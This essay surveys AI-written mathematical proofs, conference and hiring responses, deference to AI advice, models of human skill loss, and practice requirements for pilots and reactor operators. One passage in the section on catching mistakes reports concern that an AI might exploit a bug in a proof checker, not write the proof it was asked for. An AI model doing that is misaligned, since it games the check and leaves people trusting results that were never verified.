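An earlier result shows how mathematicians come to understand a proof. Since 1947 they had wanted to know whether the six-dimensional sphere has a *complex structure*, roughly a consistent way to describe each small piece of it with three complex numbers. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that it does, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", as quoted by Kakaes in *Transformation*, a column in *Quanta Magazine*. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI then formally proved a version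 of the statement, which made mathematicians more confident that it was true. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago did the necessary computations himself and wrote a clearer, more streamlined account.

Engel's account gave people an argument they could teach and adapt, and he expects them to generalise the construction. But mathematicians can do this far more easily for 100 pages than for 250,000. According to Hadari and Koberda, after OpenAI's October release mathematicians organised seminars on individual results, wrote expositions and looked for generalisations, but the volume was overwhelming. OpenAI got most of those results from a single prompt each, so machines can produce new results much faster than people can work through them.

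Even a readable proof can mislead people. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, didn't match the written proof. The theorem could still be true, but anyone who studied the written proof learned an argument that Lean hadn't checked.

Researchers may also have less reason to write a good explanation. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that they had started using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Once they have the credit, most of the benefit of explaining the proof goes to other people, which is another learning externality.

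### How mathematicians have responded

In late September a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author, and he came to suspect that AI had written all of it. He didn't think the author was deceiving anyone, and he had no particular reason to doubt the results. Hadari and Koberda say he was uneasy because a mathematical paper is no longer fairly good evidence that its author thought hard about the problem.

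The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with new rules for its 2027 meeting. Authors can submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and all submissions are public. An author must also appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may write papers with AI if they disclose any substantial use.

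STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, including many mediocre ones from people who didn't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers. The two previous meetings had each drawn about 800 submissions, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. In November STOC listed 1,665. The limit of five didn't keep the number near its old level, although there might have been even more submissions without it.

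The videos seem more useful. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, though they don't have to watch it. If the videos average 25 minutes, the 99 programme committee members could split them up and watch each one once, which would take each member about seven hours. But an author can rehearse with an AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. The videos also stay private, so they help reviewers judge whether the authors understand their work but don't help anyone else understand it.

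Live questioning would be a better test. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, also want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire people and train graduate students. These changes would reward people for understanding a result, which matters more now that they can get credit for one without understanding it.

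They will help only if young mathematicians stay in the field. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9% said more likely. According to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though few had decided to.

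People chose whether to take part, so those who were upset may have been more likely to answer. And many people who think about leaving a career never do. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, so morale may have worsened since. Some respondents had also stopped publicising unfinished work because they feared colleagues would use AI to solve the problem first. If this becomes common, mathematicians will share less of what they learn at a time when they have more to understand.

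Mathematicians disagree about how far to adapt. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) contrasts Tao, who thinks people must let go of conventional assumptions about intellect, with the mathematician Weinreich, who called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. This could keep some people practised in doing mathematics without AI, but it's unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that AI had helped to prove. If it couldn't, number theorists who avoid AI would soon find it awkward to work without citing the Riemann proof.

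### Catching mistakes

One reason for people to understand what machines know is so they can spot errors. That reason is now much weaker in pure mathematics. Mathematicians may have been slow to find the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere partly because an influential 1996 paper had ruled it out. They now think that paper was wrong, so a mistake probably survived for thirty years even though many people in the field understood the subject.

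Another example came on the day of the Riemann announcement, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers who had used AI models to look for errors were telling Vakil about problems in it.

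People still have to check that a formal statement means what they think it means, because a small mistake in a definition can make a theorem trivially true. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and had already been studied by experts. It would be much harder for a new theory in which a machine had invented hundreds of concepts.

Checking software can also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they had asked for, though Breitner hasn't seen one do this without being told to try. Developers responded by writing more checkers, 36 of them by December. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided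 that standard set theory is sound. Fixing the bugs required people who understood how the checkers worked, and having people read more proofs wouldn't have fixed them.

Few fields outside mathematics have a tool for checking results as good as Lean, which verifies proofs. Human understanding therefore matters more for catching errors in medicine, law and policy than in mathematics, where machines have made the most famous discoveries.

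### Deferring to a better source

People have always relied on knowledge they don't understand. Patients trust doctors, and mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Hadari and Koberda accept that complete intellectual independence would be incoherent, because everyone depends on other people, texts and instruments. So it isn't obvious why a bystander should worry more about a proof that no person understands than about one that only six specialists understand.

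One answer is that the bystander can ask the specialists. But machines may be able to answer questions too. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations, and Windows on Theory predicts that AI will become able to write exposition and build theories. If machines can explain what they find, people can learn any particular result when they need to, though they will still need enough training to follow the explanation and notice if it is wrong.

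*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines a stronger view called *AI preemptionism*. On this view, if a system is reliably better than you at answering some kind of question, its answer should replace your own reasons, not just add to them. The argument is that giving weight to your own less reliable judgment will make you wrong more often.

Suppose an AI is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 95% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 27.5% of cases, and the AI will be right in 86% of those. If the doctor has no other information, she will do best by always accepting the AI's answer. If she overruled it in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right only 85% of the time.

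The doctor's own opinion is still valuable. When the doctor and the AI agree, the AI is wrong less than 2% of the time, and when they disagree, it is wrong about 14% of the time. Three-quarters of the AI's mistakes occur when they disagree, so if the doctor orders a conclusive test in those cases, the share of correct diagnoses rises from 95% to nearly 99%. Someone who can only guess gains much less from this approach, because the AI is no more likely to be wrong when a guess contradicts it.

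Lange's own proposal is that people should treat the AI's answer as one reason among others. They would usually defer to a system with a good record, but they would reconsider in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A person or another system that is about as reliable disagrees.
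- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange argues that this would also help preserve expertise, because users would stay engaged. That may be true of people who already have expertise to apply, but Lange's rule doesn't provide it. A trainee who has never learned to diagnose anything has few independent reasons to weigh, and may not recognise that a case is unusual.

A preemptionist could reply that a second AI would be a better check than the doctor. If it is also right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first AI's, the two will disagree in only 9.5% of cases, and those cases will include 95% of the first AI's mistakes. This is a good reply, but AI systems that learn from similar data probably make similar mistakes. A second AI that repeats half of the first one's mistakes can expose only the other half, fewer than the doctor exposes.

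A less accurate person can therefore be a better check than a more accurate machine, as long as the person makes different mistakes. The Lean community wanted checkers written by different programmers for the same reason. The doctor is less likely to make different mistakes if they learned medicine from the same AI, or see its answer before forming an opinion. So the argument for deferring to machines also supports keeping some people who can reason independently of them, unless developers can build systems that make different mistakes from one another.

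### Could the machine be part of the person's mind?

The person and the machine may not be as separate as these arguments imply. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook the way other people use memory. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing a person without AI may be like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he knows very little.

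Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further in *AI as Part of Self*, arguing that we should think of AI as a component of a person's own thinking. The person would set goals and judge values and context, the AI would find patterns and combine information, and each would constrain the other. Hadari and Koberda worked somewhat like this. They used ChatGPT to search the literature and develop ideas for their essay, and took responsibility for the result.

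This is a good reason not to treat unaided performance as the only measure of ability. A mathematician who works well with Claude has a real skill, even if a test without Claude wouldn't detect it. But Otto wrote the address in his notebook because he had decided it was correct, and Clark and Chalmers thought the address might not count as his belief otherwise. No person has considered most of the steps in the Riemann proof.

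Gutoreva and colleagues also warn that people who habitually let AI generate explanations, weigh evidence and recommend actions may lose the ability to evaluate claims and keep track of where those claims came from. They object to delegating this work without clear boundaries, such as requirements that the AI justify its answers and signal when it is uncertain. They don't object to the loss of a skill in itself, since writing and arithmetic also changed which skills people needed.

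Otto also owns his notebook, whereas an AI company can change its model overnight or stop offering it. If the model is part of its users' minds, we have more reason to worry about who controls it.

### Control and failure

Hadari and Koberda call this worry *epistemic domination*. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people aren't free if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. In the same way, a community loses some of its autonomy if it depends entirely on systems that it can't question, scrutinise, replace or govern, even if those systems are extremely reliable.

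The Riemann proof does fairly well by this standard, because anyone with enough computing power can check it without having to trust Anthropic. But the company had some influence over when the proof was announced. According to Torres, Alpöge wrote that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. AI companies can also decide which problems their best models work on.

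The danger is greater when a government relies on AI for advice about the economy or public health. If nobody in the government can evaluate the advice, ministers may keep the formal power to decide but approve whatever the system recommends. Voters and ministers already can't evaluate most expert advice, and democracies cope by having rival experts, journalists and courts. This works because some of these people understand the subject and don't all answer to the same employer. Political control therefore requires enough independent people who understand what the machines know, though not everyone has to.

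If every AI system stopped working tomorrow, people could still check the Riemann proof as long as someone kept a compatible version of Lean running. Extending the proof would be much harder until mathematicians understood it, but that is less urgent than diagnosing dengue, which a hospital can't put off while its doctors relearn how. The hospital could pay for a second AI system as a backup, which might cost less than keeping every doctor practiced at diagnosis. A backup would help if one company's system went down, but much less if both systems had the same fault or a government cut off access to both.

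### What later generations are owed

All of these arguments weaken as machines become more reliable and easier to check and replace. Hadari and Koberda therefore consider an extreme future in which the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond people, even with AI's help. They still think people should keep doing mathematics, mainly because of what they call *intergenerational epistemic stewardship*.

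Their argument starts from three moral claims. Human flourishing is valuable for its own sake. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even if someone else already knows the answer or could find it faster. And people alive today owe it to future generations to preserve the conditions they need to develop their own abilities. Learning to think mathematically takes something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to provide for the next, so people today should keep providing it.

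Hadari and Koberda add a practical reason. AI, unlike earlier tools, can do the tasks through which people become experts. If human traditions of training disappeared, we couldn't assume that machines would restore them. The Inuit of northwest Greenland recovered the kayak because people from Baffin Island still knew how to make one. If no human community could do serious mathematics, machines would be the only available teachers, and even if they taught well, their pupils would have no independent way to tell.

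Hadari and Koberda admit that they know of no proof that human self-governance is valuable in itself, and someone who thinks a good life needs no intellectual work can reject their moral conclusion. Future people might also prefer to spend their time on other things, but keeping the tradition alive leaves that choice to them, since they may not be able to revive it once it dies.

The argument is also vague about how much stewardship requires. Hadari and Koberda want opportunities for people who wish to take part, and they don't insist on preserving today's journals, departments or careers. A government couldn't work out from this how many mathematicians to pay for, or whether to spend the money on nurses instead. Henrich's model of the Tasmanians suggests that the number of mathematicians shouldn't be very small, because hard skills need a larger group of learners to survive than easy ones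 do.

Preserving people's ability to understand mathematics seems more urgent than understanding any particular theorem. The Lean code for the Riemann proof will probably still be available in thirty years, and people can study it then if they know enough mathematics. Whether they know enough will depend partly on how many of today's graduate students stay in the field to teach them.

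## Would slower machine improvement protect human reasoning?

If machine-made proofs arrived more slowly, mathematicians would have more time to understand each one. Whether slower AI progress would help people in general keep their skills depends on what "slower" means. It could mean that AI is less accurate, that its accuracy rises less each year, or that people take longer to start using it. Adoption and improvement can happen at different speeds, since a hospital could take ten years to adopt a diagnostic system that never improves, or its doctors could already be using a system that improves overnight.

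### Capping accuracy

The knowledge-collapse model is probably the best-known argument for holding AI back, but it supports limiting AI's accuracy and has little bearing on how fast AI should improve. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the long-run results of AI systems whose accuracy never changes. If a community starts with plenty of general knowledge and its AI gradually reaches a given level of accuracy, it ends up with the same general knowledge whether that took one year or thirty. Timing matters only if the AI is too accurate for a while before someone restrains it, because general knowledge could fall below a tipping point in the meantime.

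They propose a policy with two stages. A regulator first suspends AI advice about individual cases, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the advice again but permanently caps its precision at the level that is best in the long run. The suspension is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high, and it can't restore that knowledge if it has fallen so far that it would keep shrinking even without AI.

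The regulator would enforce the cap by adding random noise to the AI's advice. In the earlier numerical example, the AI had a precision of 3, while the best precision was about 0.6. An estimate with a precision of 3 falls within one unit of the truth 92% of the time, and the regulator would have to add enough noise to lower that to 56%.

The same example illustrates what a suspension would involve. That community has no tipping point, so a cap alone would eventually restore its knowledge, but a suspension would do it faster. Suppose the regulator acts after general knowledge has fallen from 1 to 0.29. The share of successful decisions immediately drops from 39% to 29%, because people lose good advice while they still know little. It stays below 39% for four periods. After about eight periods, general knowledge is back to roughly 0.77, the level people can maintain with the capped AI, and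 the regulator can allow the advice again. About 50% of decisions then succeed.

Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their average results over an endless future, so the four bad periods have no weight in their proof. Those periods would matter a lot to a patient misdiagnosed during the suspension. A government therefore can't use the proof to decide whether a suspension's benefits outweigh its harms, even if the rest of the model is right.

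### What the logarithm means for speed

A community can tolerate more precise AI if more people share what they learn, but the benefit grows slowly. For a large community of N people, the precision at which general knowledge collapses is roughly

2(α − 1) ln N,

where α describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25. If α is 1.2, a community that becomes ten times larger can tolerate only about 0.9 more units of precision.

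This result implies that speed matters, although Acemoglu and colleagues don't develop the point. If N grows by a constant percentage each year, the collapse threshold rises by a constant amount. With α at 1.2 and N doubling annually, it rises by about 0.28 a year. AI eventually passes the threshold if it improves faster than the threshold rises, but never catches up if it improves more slowly.

But N can't double for long, because a community of a thousand people would include everyone on Earth after 23 doublings. Slower improvement would therefore only postpone a collapse, unless AI stopped improving in time or machines started adding enough general knowledge themselves.

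### How quickly skills fade and return

The collapse model leaves out skill loss, because the people in it live for one period and have no abilities to lose. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model an individual worker whose skill changes gradually:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S].

S is the worker's current skill, and S̄ is the skill they would reach by doing all the work themselves. The worker delegates a share u of the work to AI, and learns and forgets at speed κ. Skill always moves towards S̄(1 − u), so a worker who delegates half the work ends up with half their potential skill.

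If S̄ is 1 and κ is 0.2 a year, a fully skilled worker who starts delegating half the work falls to a skill level of 0.77 after three years and 0.57 after ten, and then approaches 0.5. If the worker instead takes ten years to go from delegating nothing to delegating half, their skill after ten years is 0.72 instead of 0.57. Ten years later the difference has almost gone, at 0.53 compared with 0.51. Slow adoption delays the loss, but the eventual size of the loss depends on how much the worker delegates.

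In this model, a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 3.5 years when κ is 0.2, or about 2.3 years when it is 0.3. None of these values of κ comes from data. Caosun and Aral use 0.3 in most of their examples and 0.1 for expertise that takes about a decade to build, and Catrinescu chose 0.2 because it lies between them.

The equation is probably too pessimistic about experts. The Japanese endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI for three years, and their unaided detection rates didn't fall. If they had effectively delegated half of their searching, the equation predicts that they would have lost nearly a quarter of their skill. They may have delegated much less than half, since the AI only pointed out possible growths. The equation also rules out people learning from AI, as the customer-support workers seem to have done. Caosun and Aral accept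 this limitation and say their results apply where AI replaces the mental work.

### Delaying access for beginners

In Caosun and Aral's full model, someone decides how much work to delegate by weighing extra output now against lost skill later. Output jumps immediately and skill fades over years, so even a person who foresees the loss may choose it. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years delegates 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would delegate 14%. The worker's skill ends up at 0.75 under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's own. Better incentives would change the final level of skill, but a slower rollout would not.

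A delay has a permanent effect in one important case, when AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones. Beginners then delegate heavily, lose what skill they have and delegate even more, while skilled workers get little from the AI and so keep practising. In Caosun and Aral's illustration, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, and those who start with more eventually reach their full potential.

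With the learning rate in that illustration, a complete beginner who works without AI needs about four years to reach a third of their potential. Four years without AI at the start of a career would therefore be decisive for that person. But a four-year pause in AI progress wouldn't have the same effect, because existing AI could already be good enough to stop beginners from learning. Even a complete four-year ban would help only the people who trained during it, and each new group of beginners would need its own four years without AI.

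### How good the AI is, and how fast it spreads

Catrinescu extends this model to a whole firm, in which juniors do work that people have already written down how to do and seniors do work that takes tacit knowledge. AI companies gradually learn to do more of the seniors' work. One of the model's outputs is the rate at which juniors become new experts, compared with the rate before AI:

| Version of the model | Rate of training new experts in 2035 (before AI = 1) |
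|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.36 |
| AI takes over seniors' tasks twice as fast | 0.34 |
| AI helps juniors less with their own tasks (33% more output instead of 49%) | 0.52 |
| AI helps juniors more with their own tasks (89% more output) | 0.11 |
| Managers plan ten years ahead instead of three | 0.48 |

Doubling the speed at which AI moves into expert work makes almost no difference, because most of the damage comes from juniors delegating the work they already have. The AI's usefulness for that work matters much more. This gives some support to slower improvement, since a firm trains more experts for as long as its AI stays weak.

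Some of the numbers are calibrated, such as the 49% gain for juniors, which is within the range found in experiments with real workers. But Catrinescu assumed both the learning rate and the speed at which AI takes over tacit work, so the table is better evidence about which changes matter than about what firms will look like in 2035.

### Adoption that doesn't reverse

These models describe one worker or one firm, but people also copy each other. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person either works alone or uses AI. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which is 1 for an expert, and someone using AI earns a benefit b. People sometimes reconsider their choice and tend to copy whoever earns more. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use.

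In the simplest version, a population of experts adopts AI only if b is above 1, which means that AI does better than they do. Once everyone depends on AI, b has to fall far below 1 before they go back. Anyone who gives up AI has almost no skill left, so they earn little at first and nobody wants to copy them. They may also return to AI before they have relearned much. If people copy each other almost at random, the population goes back only when b falls below

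ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider. In Lambiotte's main example ρ is 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.29, or 0.32 with the stronger copying in the simulations. An AI that is worth 0.6 would therefore never attract a population of experts, but a population that already depended on it would never leave.

When relearning is twice as fast, the threshold for going back rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which skill fades doesn't affect the threshold. If this is right, good retraining would do more to keep adoption reversible than slowing the loss of skill.

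Lambiotte also lets people experiment occasionally and examines what happens as AI improves. When b rises very slowly, adoption stays low for a long time, then jumps when b reaches about 0.86. When b rises much faster, adoption takes time to catch up, so the jump comes when b is about 1.11. If people reconsider once a week, the fast rise from 0.1 to 1.2 takes about two years and the slow one about seventy. Slower improvement therefore delays the jump from about two years to nearly fifty, but adoption still rises suddenly.

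A temporary advantage can have a lasting effect. In one set of simulations, b rises from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returns to 0.6. If the advantage lasts longer than about 16 weeks, the population usually stays dependent on AI afterward. If skill fades half as fast, the threshold is about 23 weeks.

By the same logic, a long enough suspension of AI could end a population's dependence on it, and people wouldn't necessarily go back to AI when it returned. But they would if b were above about 0.82, the level at which adoption takes off in this version of the model. Some AI systems already outperform doctors on written cases, so a suspension would probably have no lasting effect in those tasks.

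What a population will do depends on who has the skill, not just on the average level. In simulations where 70% of people start out using AI, some populations with the same average skill abandon AI and others become completely dependent on it. A given amount of skill has about three times as much influence when it belongs to people who work without AI, because others can see how well they do. This is an argument for keeping a group of people who work unaided, as Weinreich wants mathematics departments to do, and not just for slowing everyone down a little.

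Lambiotte's model builds on a similar one by Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. In their main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches about 0.925 and falls back only when the benefit drops to about 0.325. They also assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because the work becomes more alike. This discourages adoption, and if the effect is strong enough, people can always return to working without AI. An AI that produces more varied work would weaken this effect, so developers who make their systems more original could make dependence harder to reverse.

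The figures of 0.925 and 0.325 don't account for any difference in skill between people who use AI and people who don't. Frigerio and colleagues find that when this difference is included, a population is less likely to get stuck but can split into experts and dependent users.

Nobody has fitted either model to a real workforce, and the numbers depend heavily on how fast skills change. In Lambiotte's example, people reconsider their use of AI every week and their skills adapt over about five weeks. If skills took five years to adapt, as they do in Caosun and Aral's equation when κ is 0.2, ρ would be about 0.008. In the simplest version of the model, people would then give up AI only once it had become almost worthless. The models show that lock-in can follow from a few plausible assumptions, but not whether or when it will happen.

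### Is it already too late?

In Park and colleagues' model, human capability falls sharply once AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. Using scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, they put GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023 and later models at 94% to 96%. If the threshold were real, it would be too late to slow AI's improvement, and governments would have to make AI less capable or restrict its use.

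But Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They calibrated how fast people forget in each of four fields against a single measured decline, so they could choose a rate that fitted perfectly whether or not the model was right. One of the four measurements was the GPS correlation that they mistook for a 30% loss, and another was the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, which may not have been a loss of skill.

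They also fitted the model to 15 countries' scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using internet access as a measure of how much students delegated. The fit was close, but many other things changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. Neither exercise tested whether capability suddenly collapses at 85%.

Park and colleagues also say that people would preserve most of their capability if they had to do 20% of their tasks without AI, but their own simulation doesn't support this. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability ends up at 0.305 with the rule and 0.159 without it. That is 92% more, but people still lose about 70% of full capability. Even with 40% of tasks done without AI, capability reaches only 0.528. If we believed the model, the required minimum of unaided work would have to be much higher than 20%.

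We probably shouldn't believe its prediction that recovery could take centuries either. In the model, people learn in proportion to the capability they already have, so those with almost none learn extremely slowly. This could be true of a society with no teachers or records, but children start with no arithmetic and learn it in a few years because somebody teaches them. When Park and colleagues assume that people are better at learning from scratch, recovery time falls by almost two-thirds. In Caosun and Aral's equation, skill returns at the same rate however much of it a worker has lost. So whether dependence can be reversed depends mostly on whether good teachers remain.

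### What slowing down would cost

The main drawback of slower improvement is that people would wait longer for its benefits. Adenoma detection improved at the American veterans' facilities that received AI but not at the others. If AI caused the difference, doctors without it would miss adenomas in about 49 more patients out of every 1,000. A government that delayed such a tool to protect doctors' skills would accept a fairly certain harm to patients now to avoid an uncertain harm later.

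A slowdown could do even more harm in science. The collapse model gives a reason to limit advice about individual cases, but not discoveries that everyone can use. A general slowdown would delay both, and could make the loss of general knowledge worse. In the numerical example, machines needed to supply only 12% of what people had once added to general knowledge to prevent any long-run harm. If faster progress brought AI to that point sooner, slowing it down would leave people with less general knowledge for longer. A government could in principle restrict diagnostic advice and leave research tools alone, but this would be hard in practice because the same general-purpose model can advise patients and help with proofs.

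Competition is another problem. A company that sold deliberately worse advice would lose customers to one that didn't. A country that capped its AI would bear all the disadvantages, while other countries could read the research its better-trained experts produced. Governments would face the same learning externality as individuals. A cap would therefore need an agreement between many companies and countries, each of which would have good reasons to break it.

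Users could also easily get round this policy. Suppose the AI in the example has a true precision of 3, and a regulator adds noise to bring it down to 0.6. If the noise is different each time, someone who asks the same question four times and averages the answers gets a precision of 1.5. In that example, people end up worse off than they would be with no AI if the precision is above about 1.4, so asking four times would defeat the policy. The regulator could require the same noise in every answer to the same question, but then users could compare answers from different companies.

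Even a regulator that could enforce a cap wouldn't know where to set it. The best level depends on how strongly people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The best level can also be so close to the level that causes collapse that a small mistake would be disastrous.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposed remedy politically infeasible, and they are probably right. A doctor would have to tell a patient that a more accurate diagnosis existed but that the law required a less accurate one for the good of medicine. Delaying the release of a new system would be easier to defend, because nobody would have to make an existing answer worse. But in these models, a delay would only postpone the long-run effects unless people used the time to take other measures.

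### Pooling knowledge instead

Kallel and El Louadi would rather strengthen the pooling of knowledge that people have checked. Unlike a cap, this doesn't give anyone worse advice, and one hospital network can start doing it without waiting for its competitors or for other countries.

In the example, the best cap would hold the AI's precision at 0.6. The table shows how many times more people would have to share what they learn for the community to end up equally well off without a cap:

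| AI precision | Increase in the number of people sharing |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 12 times |
| 9 | 63 times |

The first of these seems achievable in many fields. Doctors at separate hospitals often learn the same things without telling each other, and a shared collection of checked cases could easily reach more than twice as many doctors. The last would be very difficult. Better pooling is therefore a good response to AI that is moderately better than today's, but it can't keep up with rapid improvement for long.

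The two approaches could work together. If AI precision took fifteen years instead of five to rise from 3 to 6, a profession would need to increase its pooling by about 11% a year instead of 38%. The benefit of slower improvement would then depend on people using the extra time to pool more. But programmers, at least, now share much less on public forums than they did in 2022.

Pooling also doesn't directly help a person who has stopped practising. A surgeon with access to every checked case can still lose the ability to operate, and a trainee can read them all without learning to make a diagnosis. Slower AI improvement doesn't solve this problem either, because existing AI can already do much of a beginner's work.

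## Which arrangements keep people able to reason without the machine?

A *practice floor* is a rule requiring a minimum amount of recent unaided or hands-on work. Nuclear power and aviation have had such rules for decades. The rules require practice directly, whereas slowing AI down wouldn't by itself give anyone more of it. How well they protect skill seems to depend on what they count as practice.

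### Practice floors in control rooms and cockpits

According to eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, a US federal regulation, an operator at a nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That is about a ninth of the hours in a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. Gan and Gan add that operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

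The tests and drills probably protect operators' skill more than the required hours do. Most shifts are presumably uneventful, so an operator could meet the minimum by watching automated systems run the plant, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

The rule for airline pilots is less demanding. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. Pilots who miss the minimum must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't cover how much of a flight pilots should fly by hand.

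The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on encouragement to keep pilots able to fly without automation. Its 2013 alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*, reported a rise in manual handling errors and asked airlines to give pilots suitable opportunities to fly by hand. A 2016 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, reported that the FAA could not tell whether pilots were doing so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had validated the figure across the industry.

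Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Another two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in.

Asking pilots how much they practise isn't a good substitute for measuring it. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But the pilots' average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard.

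In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA advised airlines not to require a set number of hours of hand-flying, such as ten a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the quota. It wanted captains to judge when hand-flying was appropriate. This is sensible, because a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot in bad weather. But nobody knows how many hours a pilot needs, so in practice airlines are left with no minimum.

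The regulators have changed their positions little since. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) again offers recommended practices. The European regulator, EASA, reported in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some airlines required full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about hand-flying on normal flights, and its advice isn't binding either. It recommends that airlines use flight data to monitor how hand-flying affects precision, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

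Engineers can also try to make the human skill unnecessary. NRC's *Part 53*, the US nuclear regulator's new framework for licensing reactors, lets some operators work under a general licence instead of applying for individual ones. The general licence is for operators of plants with "self-reliant mitigation", which means the plants don't rely on people for core safety functions, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* welcomes the change because operator requirements designed for large plants can make smaller ones much more expensive.

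If a plant stays safe when its operators do nothing, it makes little sense to pay for as much practice as at a plant that relies on them to act. A diagnostic agent is different, because a misdiagnosed patient is safe only if somebody notices the error. Before dropping a minimum practice requirement, a regulator would need good evidence that the system can handle its own failures, not just that it rarely fails.

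### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan would set the minimum amount of practice by what people can do rather than by how many hours they work. An organisation first chooses a type of error and the share of those errors its staff must catch when the automated checker is unavailable. It then works out how much skill that takes.

In their model, if people wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is

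Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. B is the evidence that people without special training can use, K is what the staff's skill adds, and C is what the checker adds. B is 0.25 in Gan and Gan's illustration, while C is 2.25 for the weakest checker and 16 for the best. When a checker fails, C falls to zero.

Suppose the staff have a K of 5.12. With the weakest checker, their skill raises the share of errors caught from 47% to 87%. With the best checker, it raises the share only from 99.1% to 99.9%, so the organisation pays for less practice. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill organisations would choose to keep if they wanted to minimise their total costs, including the harm from missed errors:

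| Checker | Skill kept (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

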